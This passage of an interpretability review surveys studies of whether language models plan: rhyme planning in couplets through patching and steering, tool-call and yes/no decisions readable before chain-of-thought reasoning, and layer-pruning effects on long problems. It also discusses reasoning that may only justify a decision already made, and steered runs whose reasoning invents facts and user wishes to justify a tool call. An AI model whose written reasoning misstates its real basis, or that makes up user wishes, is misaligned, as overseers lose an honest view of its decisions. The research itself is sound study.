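One patch, made at the word "fright" itself, produced the line "and hoped that someone would appear". Ma and Rui used five pairs of words with similar meanings, such as "doom" and "dread" or "grief" and "pain", so the subject stays almost the same while the rhyme changes. They drew 20 completions per pair for each layer and position. The rhyme rate is the share of completions that rhymed with the corrupted word.

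In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 of 62 gave a rate of 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.78. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. The researchers also replaced the states at all layers together, which gave these rates:

| Model | Last word of line one patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
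| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B followed the altered line break in 67% of completions, even though the word "fright" was still in the prompt with its own states intact, and later positions could have attended to it.

When Ma and Rui patched the last word in this model's early layers, the rhyme changed, but the effect fell sharply around layer 30, just as the effect of patching the line break rose. They call this a handoff. Before layer 30, the state at "fright" determines the rhyme, but in later layers the line break has its own copy of the information, so changing the state at "fright" no longer makes much difference.

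Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B show no such handoff. Patching the last word in their later layers still changed the rhyme, even though the line break had already had many layers to copy the sound of "fright". The two positions then carried different sounds, and the models rhymed with the last word. Probes could decode the rhyme from the line break, but the information there has little influence on the rhyme the models produce.

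Hanna and Ameisen found the same mismatch when they repeated an experiment by Dong and colleagues, in which a probe at the end of a prompt predicts which animal a model will add to a story. The probe again did well in Llama-3-8B, scoring 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the states at the last token of one prompt, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Llama-3-8B and the Qwen3 models they tested switched to the second prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The last token's states apparently don't determine the animal, even when a probe can use them to predict it.

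The sample is small, with only five prompt pairs, and the rates for individual pairs at layer 33 ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Ma and Rui calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing five pairs at random from these five, with repeats allowed, which can produce only 126 different sets. Such an interval is likely to be too narrow for couplets in general. Layer 33 was also the best of 62 layers, though the all-layer figure of 67% doesn't depend on picking one.

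A larger steering experiment supports the main contrast. For each of ten rhyme sounds, Ma and Rui averaged the states from 100 first lines. They then added the difference between two of these averages to the state at the line break. In layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. The same method had no measurable effect in the other two large models. The effect in Gemma-3-27B is therefore well established, though its exact size is not.

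### Five attention heads

Ma and Rui also traced how the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Each layer's attention has many heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights over earlier positions. Ma and Rui ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word of the first line. Three heads gave that word at least 95% of their attention. Patching any one head at the line break, or the top three together, had no measurable effect, but patching the top five together gave a rhyme rate of 46%.

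That test replaces everything the five heads output at the line break. To follow only one route, the researchers used path patching, which takes two runs. In the first, they ran the clean prompt with only the state at the last word corrupted, and recorded what the five heads output at the line break. In the second, they ran the clean prompt again and replaced only those heads' outputs at the line break with the recorded ones. Any change in the rhyme must then have come from the last word, through these heads, to the line break.

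Patching five heads gave a rate of 57%, about 90% of the 63% from replacing the whole state. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. Five was the best set size tried, and sets of up to nine heads recovered between 70% and 90% of the whole-state rate, so the 90% figure somewhat overstates the typical result. All five heads are in layers 28 and 30, where the handoff takes place.

Patching three heads has no effect and patching five has nearly the full effect, probably because the unpatched heads still pass on the old rhyme. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* describes similar redundancy in a Llama 3.2 model, where three heads have nearly identical attention patterns. When the researchers switched off all three, the model could no longer produce any rhyming words, but leaving any one of them on restored the ability.

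### Steering 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) divide planning into two parts in *What's the Plan?*. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of a later word at an earlier position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. They tested for both in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Their method was steering with average differences, which Ma and Rui later borrowed. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged a layer's hidden state over 85 first lines of each kind and computed

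$$s_\ell = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_\ell^{\text{pain}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{sick}}\big)$$

They added this vector at a single position, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and had the model complete 20 new lines 50 times each. Steering the last word worked in every model, and nearly all the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Steering the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Gemma3 27B is also the model in which Ma and Rui found the handoff using different prompts, so the two groups' results agree.

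Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present from 1 billion parameters. The results of steering at the last word aren't enough on their own to support that claim. This steering typically works in the lower layers, where the state at "sick" mostly represents the word "sick". Changing that state to resemble "pain" is close to editing the prompt, and a model that doesn't plan would also rhyme with "pain" if it attended back to the edited state.

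To test for backward planning, they took a second line the model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted its last word and the whole first line, and asked the model to finish it. With the first line gone, only the words of the second line could favour the original rhyme. In every model, the completions had the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering also tended to lead to the new rhyme, nearly as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

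This is good evidence that the rhyme influences words before the last one, but it doesn't show how early the influence begins. A model that selected "trick" only one word in advance could write "every" to fit it and still pass the test. The poem's subject may also help a model pass. A first line that ends in "night" makes a second line about stars more likely, and a model might well end that line with "light" even without representing that the lines should rhyme.

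In Gemma2 9B, the influence appears to come late in the second line. Maar and colleagues examined four couplets in which steering the line break changed the wording partway through that line. Replacing the outputs of just two attention heads with their outputs under steering recovered 59% to 93% of the change. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they made a substantial difference only at certain positions, usually near the end of the second line.

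### Preparing the way for a word

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if one of its internal representations causes it both to output a particular word later and to write a context that suits that word. Their simplest test uses "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first output "an", so it needs some information about the noun when it chooses the article.

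Qwen3-14B got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always chose "a". Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find features for words like "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less probable in cases the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more probable in cases the model had got wrong. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

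To test whether the "accountant" features just happen to push the output directly towards "an", the researchers froze all other features, leaving only that direct push. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through other features, including ones that promote "an". Maar and colleagues similarly report that steering at a question mark towards a different answer also changed the article before that answer. This is convincing evidence of planning, though only one word beyond the next.

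In couplets, by contrast, the larger Qwen3 models usually show little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending become active. They make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound to be rhymed. Strengthening these features early made the models rhyme more than two words sooner than usual. Suppressing them cut the rhyming rate to below 20% on couplets that the larger models had previously rhymed correctly.

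Hanna and Ameisen also suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the 14-billion-parameter model. That meets their condition for forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original and the steered second lines and had the model finish each under steering. It produced the new rhyme equally often from both, so the earlier words in the steered lines did little to make that rhyme more likely.

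That test could miss weak preparation, because the still-active steering may be enough to produce the new rhyme from almost any line. The test by Maar and colleagues removes both the steering and the first line, so it is more sensitive to what the words themselves contribute. Both results can be right if the models prepare for a rhyme only in the last few words.

Hanna and Ameisen found some direct evidence of such short-range preparation. In a minority of couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Strengthening such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced fitting phrases, such as "had a recurring dream" when the target was "dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, at most 10% of outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

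### What counts as a plan

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that meet two conditions. First, the future word must be among the feature's top tokens when the feature is passed through the model's output map. Second, suppressing the feature at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one word in between, and remove the future word from the text.

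No feature in the couplet met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only immediately before the word, so Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvised. But a feature for the sound of "grab it" might well fail the first condition, since it needn't promote "habit" in particular. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a stored word than against a stored sound.

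In Python problems, by contrast, the same model switched between planning and improvisation, sometimes from one token to the next. One program sorted pairs of values by their second element, which requires the index "1" later in the line. Suppressing features for "1" made the model close the bracket early, and the "1" never appeared. But anything that made the model close the bracket early would have removed the "1" too, so I would want a control that suppresses equally large groups of features for unrelated words and measures how often the bracket still closes early.

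The position of an intervention matters as much as its effect. Jacopin first described a result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as a replication of the Haiku study, then corrected that description in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* in July 2026. The steering had worked only at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. Adding a word's feature at that position can directly cause the model to output the word, even if the model had not planned it.

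In the later stress test of four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, Jacopin also had models write the whole last line of a four-line poem, starting from the line break before it. Steering at the line break usually made the added word the first word of that line (in 703 of 720 samples in one experiment) and didn't change the rhyme. Replacing the line break's states at every layer with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. This last test doesn't use Jacopin's transcoders, so its result doesn't depend on whether they captured the relevant features.

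These studies use different criteria for planning. A model may represent the sound of the rhyme, store a specific rhyme word at the line break, or adjust the words leading up to the rhyme to fit it.

| Study | Does changing the line break change the rhyme? | Do earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes, in the published examples |
| Maar and colleagues, 23 models | Clearly in two model types | Yes, to some extent in all |
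| Ma and Rui, 14 models | Only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Hanna and Ameisen, five Qwen3 models | Tested at the end of line one: often in larger models | Little, and mostly nearby |
| Nainani and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | No qualifying feature | No |
| Jacopin, four small models | No | Not tested |

The disagreement over whether all models plan rhymes or only a few do is partly about what counts as planning. Every model that rhymes must use the sound of the first line at some point, so if that counts, nearly all models plan. If the information must be present at the line break, few of the open models qualify. It is unclear whether size explains which ones do, since Gemma2 9B responds to steering there while the larger Gemma-3-12B does not respond to patching. A stricter definition also requires the words before the rhyme to prepare for it, and most of the evidence for that outside Haiku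 concerns short phrases.

### A sound or a word

In Gemma-3-27B, the line-break state copied from the "fear" prompt may contain a chosen ending, such as "appear", or only the sound that the ending must match. In the second case, the model could choose the word just before writing it. Ma and Rui's patching score can't distinguish these cases because it counts any word that rhymes with "fear".

Their path patching results fit the simpler account. In the first run they changed only the last word of line one, and most of the effect reached the line break through heads that attend to that word. Turning a sound into candidate words would probably involve the MLPs, but patching the MLPs at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. This isn't conclusive, because the state at "fear" has already passed through 28 layers when the first of the five heads reads it, and those layers could have produced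 candidates there.

Other models do represent sounds. Hanna and Ameisen found separate features for the vowel and the final consonant of a rhyme in Qwen3. In the Llama 3.2 model studied in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, one attention head attends to the word to be rhymed and promotes similar-sounding words, such as "back" for "track". A sound represented at the line break is still planning information in the weak sense, since it narrows down a word several tokens ahead, but it is also a memory of a word the model has just read.

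To tell the two apart, a researcher could patch in states from two poems that need the same rhyme but usually end in different words, say "night" and "light". Call the states $h_1$ and $h_2$. If they carry only the sound, then for every possible last word $w$

$$P(w \mid h_1\ \text{patched in}) = P(w \mid h_2\ \text{patched in})$$

If each state instead produced the ending of the poem it came from, it would have to contain more than the rhyme sound. The extra information might still be the poem's subject, because a line about lamps makes "light" more likely even if the model hasn't chosen a word. The two poems would therefore need to match in subject as well. The suppression of "rabbit" in Haiku comes closest to this test, because the researchers weakened the features for a single word while keeping the prompt, and therefore the subject and rhyme, the same.

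## Decisions held before the model writes its reasoning

When a model starts a line of verse, the rhyme it has planned is only a few words away. Many models now write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before they answer or act, and several groups have tested whether the hidden states already contain the choice before that reasoning starts. If they do, the reasoning may justify a decision already made. But a probe of those states may also score well if they contain only an inclination that the reasoning usually confirms.

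### Calling a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied the choice to call a tool, which means sending a command to an outside program such as a weather service. Each prompt contains a user's request and usually a list of tools, and the model either calls one or replies in words. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. A linear probe on the model's internal state just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.95 in three.

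Here too, the prompt may reveal much of the answer. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, and the BFCL test mixes requests that suit the available tools with requests that don't.

The researchers averaged the model's early states across runs with a tool call and across runs without one, then steered along the difference between the two averages to change the model's choice. The table gives the share of 100 held-out decisions that flipped at the strongest steering setting.

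| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Same, reasoning turned off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Same, reasoning turned off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

In a control experiment, steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped 0% of decisions in every model and benchmark, so general disturbance from steering can't explain the flips in the main experiment.

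In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Qwen normally explains that it can't play music. Under steering, its reasoning ended in a call to set the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen on When2Call. In 53 of those, the reasoning relied on invented facts, settings or user wishes.

These results show that the direction influences the choice, but not that it acts on a decision made before the reasoning. The researchers steered the model both while it processed the prompt and while it generated text, so the choice could have changed at any point. Steering also worked better with reasoning turned on. If steering only altered a decision the model had already made, turning the reasoning off should make little difference. Much of the effect may therefore pass through the reasoning, or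 build up over the many steered tokens.

### Answering yes or no

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using questions with two possible answers. Five instruction-tuned models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows logically, whether an action is socially acceptable and whether a statement about sport is plausible. The probe read the model's state at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", along the direction given by the difference between the average states before "yes" and "no" answers. Its AUROC for predicting the model's answer was mostly above 0.9, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

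As a baseline, Cox and colleagues steered with random directions of the same length, each at right angles to the probe's. The probe's direction flipped more answers than the random ones for every model and task, most clearly in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But the random directions also flipped many answers, and their rate generally levelled off near 50%, as one would expect if a strong push leaves the model choosing at random between two options. A flip rate of 50% would therefore be weak evidence here that the probe's direction matters, whereas in the tool experiment the unrelated direction flipped nothing.

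The steering began only after the prompt, so it didn't change the state in which the probe had found the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether that state causes the answer. The steering also continued through the tokens of the final answer, where it could have favoured "yes" or "no" directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and suggest stopping the steering before the answer phrase. They interpret their result as evidence that a direction available before the reasoning influences the answer, but leave open whether steering changes an early commitment.

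They also tested GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason. Its early states predicted the answer less well on three of the four tasks. On anachronisms the AUROC was still above 0.9, but steering had a negligible effect there too.

### A choice stored at the end of the user's turn

Patching can change an early state without directly editing anything the model writes later. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, each in both orders, and let it choose which task to complete. They copied the state at the end-of-turn token, which marks the end of the user's message, from one order into the other. If the model prefers the same task in both orders, it picks opposite slots in the two runs, so copying the choice should reverse its answer.

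Patching all layers together flipped the answer in 56.9% of 9,611 orderings. In a separate test on 932 orderings, the researchers patched one layer at a time. The flip rate rose over layers 25 to 27, stayed above half from 28 to 34 and fell to almost zero at 35. A probe could still read the model's preference from the token well after layer 35, but by then patching the state almost never changed the choice.

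Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Gemma outputs its choice immediately, without a chain of reasoning, so the state has to encode the choice for only a few tokens. A reasoning model might form the same state and then switch to a different choice.

They also tested what the copied state contains. On 200 orderings for which the ordinary swap flipped about 84% of answers, they changed the prompt that received the state:

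- Renaming the options from "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2" left the flip rate at about 75%.
- Replacing both tasks with unrelated ones reduced it to about 31%.

The state apparently encodes both which slot to pick and which task the model preferred. The slot information can influence the model even when the slot contains a task that the original prompt never mentioned.

### Stored choices and stored values

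A stored choice identifies an option, whereas a stored value indicates how good the option is and therefore how it compares with alternatives introduced later. If the model chooses the task with the higher value, it chooses B whether A and B have values of 3 and 5 or 3 and 50, so a state that holds only "B" can't distinguish these cases.

The 31% result is evidence of a stored choice, because an instruction to take the second slot contains nothing about the worth of the new task in that slot. The part tied to the preferred task is harder to classify, because "pick this task" and "this task is worth 5" both favour that task when it is present. One could test which is stored by copying the state into a prompt that offers the preferred task alongside one the model likes more. A stored choice should still push the model towards the originally preferred task, while a stored value should leave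 it free to pick the one it likes more.

Gilg and colleagues provide separate evidence about values. They estimated a utility for each task from many of the model's pairwise choices, then trained a linear probe to predict it from prompts that contained only that task. These prompts offered no second option, so the probe could not have been reading a stored choice. Its predictions still correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma, and at 0.83 for topics absent from the probe's training data. The probe also beat one trained on the representations of a separate text encoder, so the subject of the task doesn't fully explain the result. The utilities measure which tasks the model tends to pick rather than how well it will do them, so they are value information only in a loose sense.

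Adding the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved the rate at which the model chose the favoured task from about 1% to 99%. This worked best at layer 23, before the layers where the end-of-turn patch took effect. The order suggests that the model evaluates the tasks and then stores its choice. But removing the direction altogether left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, so the model doesn't depend on it. In a small pilot on the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted utilities even better, but steering hardly changed the choice.

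### States moved out of a reasoning run

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with written reasoning on 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic and common sense. For each token of the reasoning, they copied the hidden state at a late layer into the last position of a prompt that asks for just the answer. They called a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

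A linear probe separated the two kinds of state with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. But earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so the probe might only detect where in the reasoning a state came from. Mehrafarin and Konstas checked this with two control tasks:

- The origin control gives every state at a certain position, say the 40th token, the same random label, whatever the question. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising positions. It scored 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen.
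- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. If 20% of the states at the 40th token were recovering, 20% still have that label, but on random questions. A probe can learn only how often each position succeeds. It scored 0.55 and 0.53.

Position therefore explains little of the result. Question difficulty might explain more, as it can for other probes of success. The two controls don't rule this out, because they also break the link between a question and its labels. Comparing states only within the same chain of reasoning would rule out difficulty as an explanation.

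For each question, the researchers then computed a direction by subtracting half the average of its failed states from the average of its recovering states. Before the model answered, they rotated the last prompt state to point in that direction without changing its length.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Answer after full reasoning | 69% | 77% |
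| Direct, rotated to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct, rotated to the average failed state | 9% | 16% |
| Direct, rotated to the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |

The 85% and 86% figures depend on knowing the right answer in advance, because it determines which states count as recovering. Llama's reasoning provides about 185 states per question, and on a yes-or-no question a state that produced a random answer would count as recovering half the time. A useful control would be to build directions towards a chosen wrong answer in the same way. If those worked as well, the method would show that late states can force an answer whether or not the model had worked it out.

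The results also do not establish that the information was present before the reasoning. All the states that produced the recovery came from text the model had already begun to write, and using a regression to predict the direction from the direct prompt's own state brought no gain. On grade-school arithmetic, the rotated Llama model wrote an average of 39 tokens, including short calculations, so the rotation seems to have started the model reasoning there rather than supplied a finished answer.

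### A lean or a settled decision

When a model is sampled repeatedly from one prompt, its state at the end of the prompt is the same in every run. If the model calls a tool in 90% of runs, a probe of that state can find only the 90% tendency, not which runs will call the tool.

High probe scores are compatible with such leans. Let half the prompts lead to a tool call with probability $q$ and the other half with probability $1-q$, and let the probe identify the two groups perfectly. A random run with a tool call then outranks a random run without one with probability $q^2$, and the two tie with probability $2q(1-q)$. Counting ties as half,

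$$\text{AUROC} = q^2 + q(1-q) = q$$

A probe could therefore reach an AUROC of 0.95 by perfectly reading the model's initial leaning, if the reasoning then reversed that leaning in one run out of twenty. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that the probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end in just over 80% of cases. Some of the mismatches may be probe errors, but in others the reasoning may have changed the model's decision.

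*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates two quantities that are easy to confuse here. One is the probability that the model's answer would be correct if it had to stop now, and the other is the probability that its final answer will be correct. The same distinction applies to choices:

$$\pi_0 = P(\text{tool call} \mid \text{stop now}), \qquad \Phi_0 = P(\text{tool call} \mid \text{reason first})$$

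A probe trained on final choices estimates $\Phi_0$, a forecast of the decision. If the decision is already settled, $\pi_0$ and $\Phi_0$ must both be close to 0 or both close to 1. The two can differ widely when they measure correctness. Llama answers 9% of the grade-school arithmetic questions correctly when it responds immediately and 85% after reasoning.

Even when a model's reasoning supports its answer, the model may only be giving the answer it already leaned toward. Cox and colleagues tested this by changing the reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or an edited version that implied the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges cover the five models.

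| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answer changed, reasoning removed | Answer changed, opposite reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the anachronism task, the probe predicted the models' answers almost perfectly and the models rarely needed the reasoning, yet contrary reasoning changed most of the answers. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as "held defeasibly". On the social acceptability task, the probe did equally well, but the models kept their answers much more often when given contrary reasoning. The probe's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how firmly a model holds an answer.

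Tracking the preferred answer through the reasoning gives a more direct measure. Okcu and colleagues found that their agents' preferred action switched 6.0 times on average before settling, typically around the middle of the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that, of the arithmetic runs that ended correctly, fewer than 5% already gave the right answer when stopped after the first step. By contrast, on one general-knowledge question in *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe was over 90% confident of DeepSeek-R1's answer as soon as the prompt ended. This fits the early answers Xu and colleagues found on such questions.

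Runs in which the reasoning reverses the lean are the most informative, but they are rare. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. In five of six runs that ended in "drive", a second model, trained to answer questions about hidden states, still read "walk" immediately before Qwen3-8B committed to its answer. Qwen3-8B may have reversed its lean at the last moment, or the readout may have tracked something other than the decision, such as an option under discussion. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) documents a related problem, in which a probe for the final answer may instead detect the option the model is about to mention.

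A stronger test would patch only the state before the reasoning, sample many chains of reasoning with and without the patch, and include arguments against the patched choice in the later text. If the early state holds a settled decision, the patch should change the final choice despite those arguments. If it holds only a lean, the patch should have less effect as the arguments get stronger. The early state might also have no effect, because the model can work out the choice again from the prompt. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, propose that this happens when models write code. They could read the next operation from a model's states several tokens before it wrote the corresponding code. But when they changed what certain attention heads read from the task description partway through, the model switched to a different operation.

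## What removing layers shows

If a middle layer holds a plan that the model uses, removing that layer should hurt tasks that need planning. Several studies report a similar result, that a language model with a few layers missing still does well on multiple-choice tests but fails at long mathematics problems. Most of the researchers removed layers to make models smaller and faster, a method called layer pruning. But any kind of damage has more chances to cause a wrong answer in a long problem, so these failures may have nothing to do with plans.

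### What a missing layer takes with it

To skip a layer, a researcher passes the hidden state through unchanged. If $u_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream, skipping layer 20 deletes $u_{20}$. It also alters $u_{21}$ and all later additions, because those layers now receive a different input. What layers 1 to 19 added stays in place. A probe on the hidden state after layer 20 reads the whole sum up to that point. If layer 12 wrote a plan into the stream, the probe may find it at layer 20, but removing layer 20 won't delete it.

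Skipping a layer tests whether later computation depends on what that layer adds. The layer might add a plan, a piece of arithmetic, or an adjustment that puts the state into the form the next layer was trained to take as input.

To remove several layers, researchers need a rule for choosing them. A common one, Block Influence, measures how much a layer changes the direction of the hidden state:

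$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \text{average of } \cos(h_{\ell-1}, h_\ell)$$

One rule removes the layers with the lowest scores first, and another removes layers from the end of the network backwards. Removing a set of layers shows how much depth the model can lose, but not which layers mattered, because the effects of removing single layers don't simply add up.

A researcher can also retrain the shortened model. If the lost ability soon returns, the remaining layers can support it after retraining. If it doesn't, the ability may need the extra depth, or the retraining may have been too short.

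### Long problems and multiple choice

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and one or two from s1.1-7B, both trained for long reasoning. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, declined slowly as layers were removed. Its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that take thousands of tokens of reasoning, was near zero once a tenth of the layers were removed. Averaged over three ways of choosing the layers, the model solved 44.8% of the AIME24 problems with one layer missing and 14.8% with two, even with 8,192 tokens for reasoning.

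Wang and colleagues also removed each layer in turn. Nearly every removal hurt performance on AIME24, so this test does little to help locate a planning layer.

How much a layer appears to matter also depends on how the test collects answers. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, ran MMLU on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with one layer removed at a time and scored it in three ways. When they compared the probabilities of the listed options or of their continuations, only the first few layers were critical. When the model had to write until it reached an answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in score. The questions were the same, so having to write out the answer must account for some of the sensitivity to removing those layers.

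On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Song and colleagues found that removing certain layers of Qwen3-8B, including layers 6, 23 and 35, lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. Layer 35 is the model's last layer (counting from 0), so it can't store a plan for use at later positions. Removing just one of its attention heads could still lower accuracy by about 60 points. A large drop in accuracy on multi-step problems is therefore not evidence that the removed part held a plan.

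The sensitive layers also differ between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Song and colleagues found them in the early and middle part of the network. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of removing single layers from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Performance on mathematics and coding dropped sharply, but the layers that caused the drops were at different depths in each model. Performance on summarizing news articles mostly held up.

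They then removed a quarter of the layers, chosen by Block Influence, and retrained each model on answers written by the intact version. The table gives the share of the original score that remained, averaged over seven multiple-choice tests and over four tasks that require written answers (mathematics, two coding tests and summaries).

| Model | Multiple-choice tests | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
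| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 63.4% |
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 46.8% |

Part of this gap comes from guessing. In a different run, a pruned Llama kept 72.9% of its score on WinoGrande, where each question has two options and guessing gets about 50%. Its accuracy fell from about 73.9% to 53.9%, so it kept only 16% of its lead over chance. Guessing earns almost nothing on mathematics problems where the model writes its own answer. But guessing can't explain the whole gap, because the Llama in the table kept 98.4% of its MMLU score.

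### How small errors add up

Suppose a problem takes $n$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single mistake makes the final answer wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a right answer is $p^n$. Now suppose removing a layer lowers $p$ from 99% to 97%, regardless of what the step is about.

| Steps | Intact model, $p = 0.99$ | Damaged model, $p = 0.97$ |
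|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 73.7% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 21.8% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 0.2% |

In this example, the removed layer has nothing to do with planning. Removing it lowers the score on a one-step test by 2 points, which many studies would dismiss as noise, and lowers the score on a 50-step test from about 61% to 22%. Someone who saw only these two results might conclude that the layer was essential for planning and irrelevant to everything else.

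Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, but the problem remains. If a model errs on 2% of steps and corrects half of those errors, its effective $p$ is 99%. Damage that only stops the corrections lowers $p$ to 98%, and accuracy over 50 steps falls from 61% to 36%.

One of Shrestha and colleagues' examples shows this kind of failure. A man has 4 chickens, ends up with 8 times as many, and each lays 6 eggs a day. How many eggs does he collect in a week? The pruned model followed the right plan, multiplying 4 by 8, then by 6, then by 7. But it computed 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and then got the last multiplication wrong too.

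To test arithmetic alone, Shrestha and colleagues asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scored only the first token of the answer, which had to be a single digit. Removing one layer near the middle of Llama also lowered accuracy substantially on this test, even though the model did not have to plan a chain of reasoning. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy across three models to 29%. Retraining brought Llama back to about 50%, compared with 60% for the intact model.

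Damage of that size could plausibly account for Llama's losses on word problems. Its GSM8K score fell from 79.3% to 51.5% after pruning and the most favourable retraining they tried. If we assume, only for illustration, that a typical problem took five steps, $p$ would have to fall from about 95.5% to 87.6%. That is a loss of about 8 points per step, compared with 10 points on the one-token test. The comparison is rough because the one-token questions combine two operations and the retraining was different.

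A better test would measure $p$ on the problems themselves, by giving the pruned model a correct solution up to some point and scoring only the next step. If it got 97% of these steps right, compounding errors alone would predict 22% accuracy on 50-step problems, without assuming a planning layer. If it still got 99% right but failed at whole problems, the removed layer must have done something that single steps don't require, possibly planning.

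Independent slips can't be the whole explanation, however. Wang and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any of up to 32 attempts was right. If a pruned model had a 15% chance on every problem and every attempt, 32 attempts would solve

$$1 - 0.85^{32} \approx 0.994$$

or over 99% of the problems. In fact, models with two or more layers missing stayed well below the intact one however many attempts they had. They must fail at some problems nearly every time. That could mean a lost plan, but a model that always gets the same multiplication wrong would also fail every time.

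### Taking the same amount from the width

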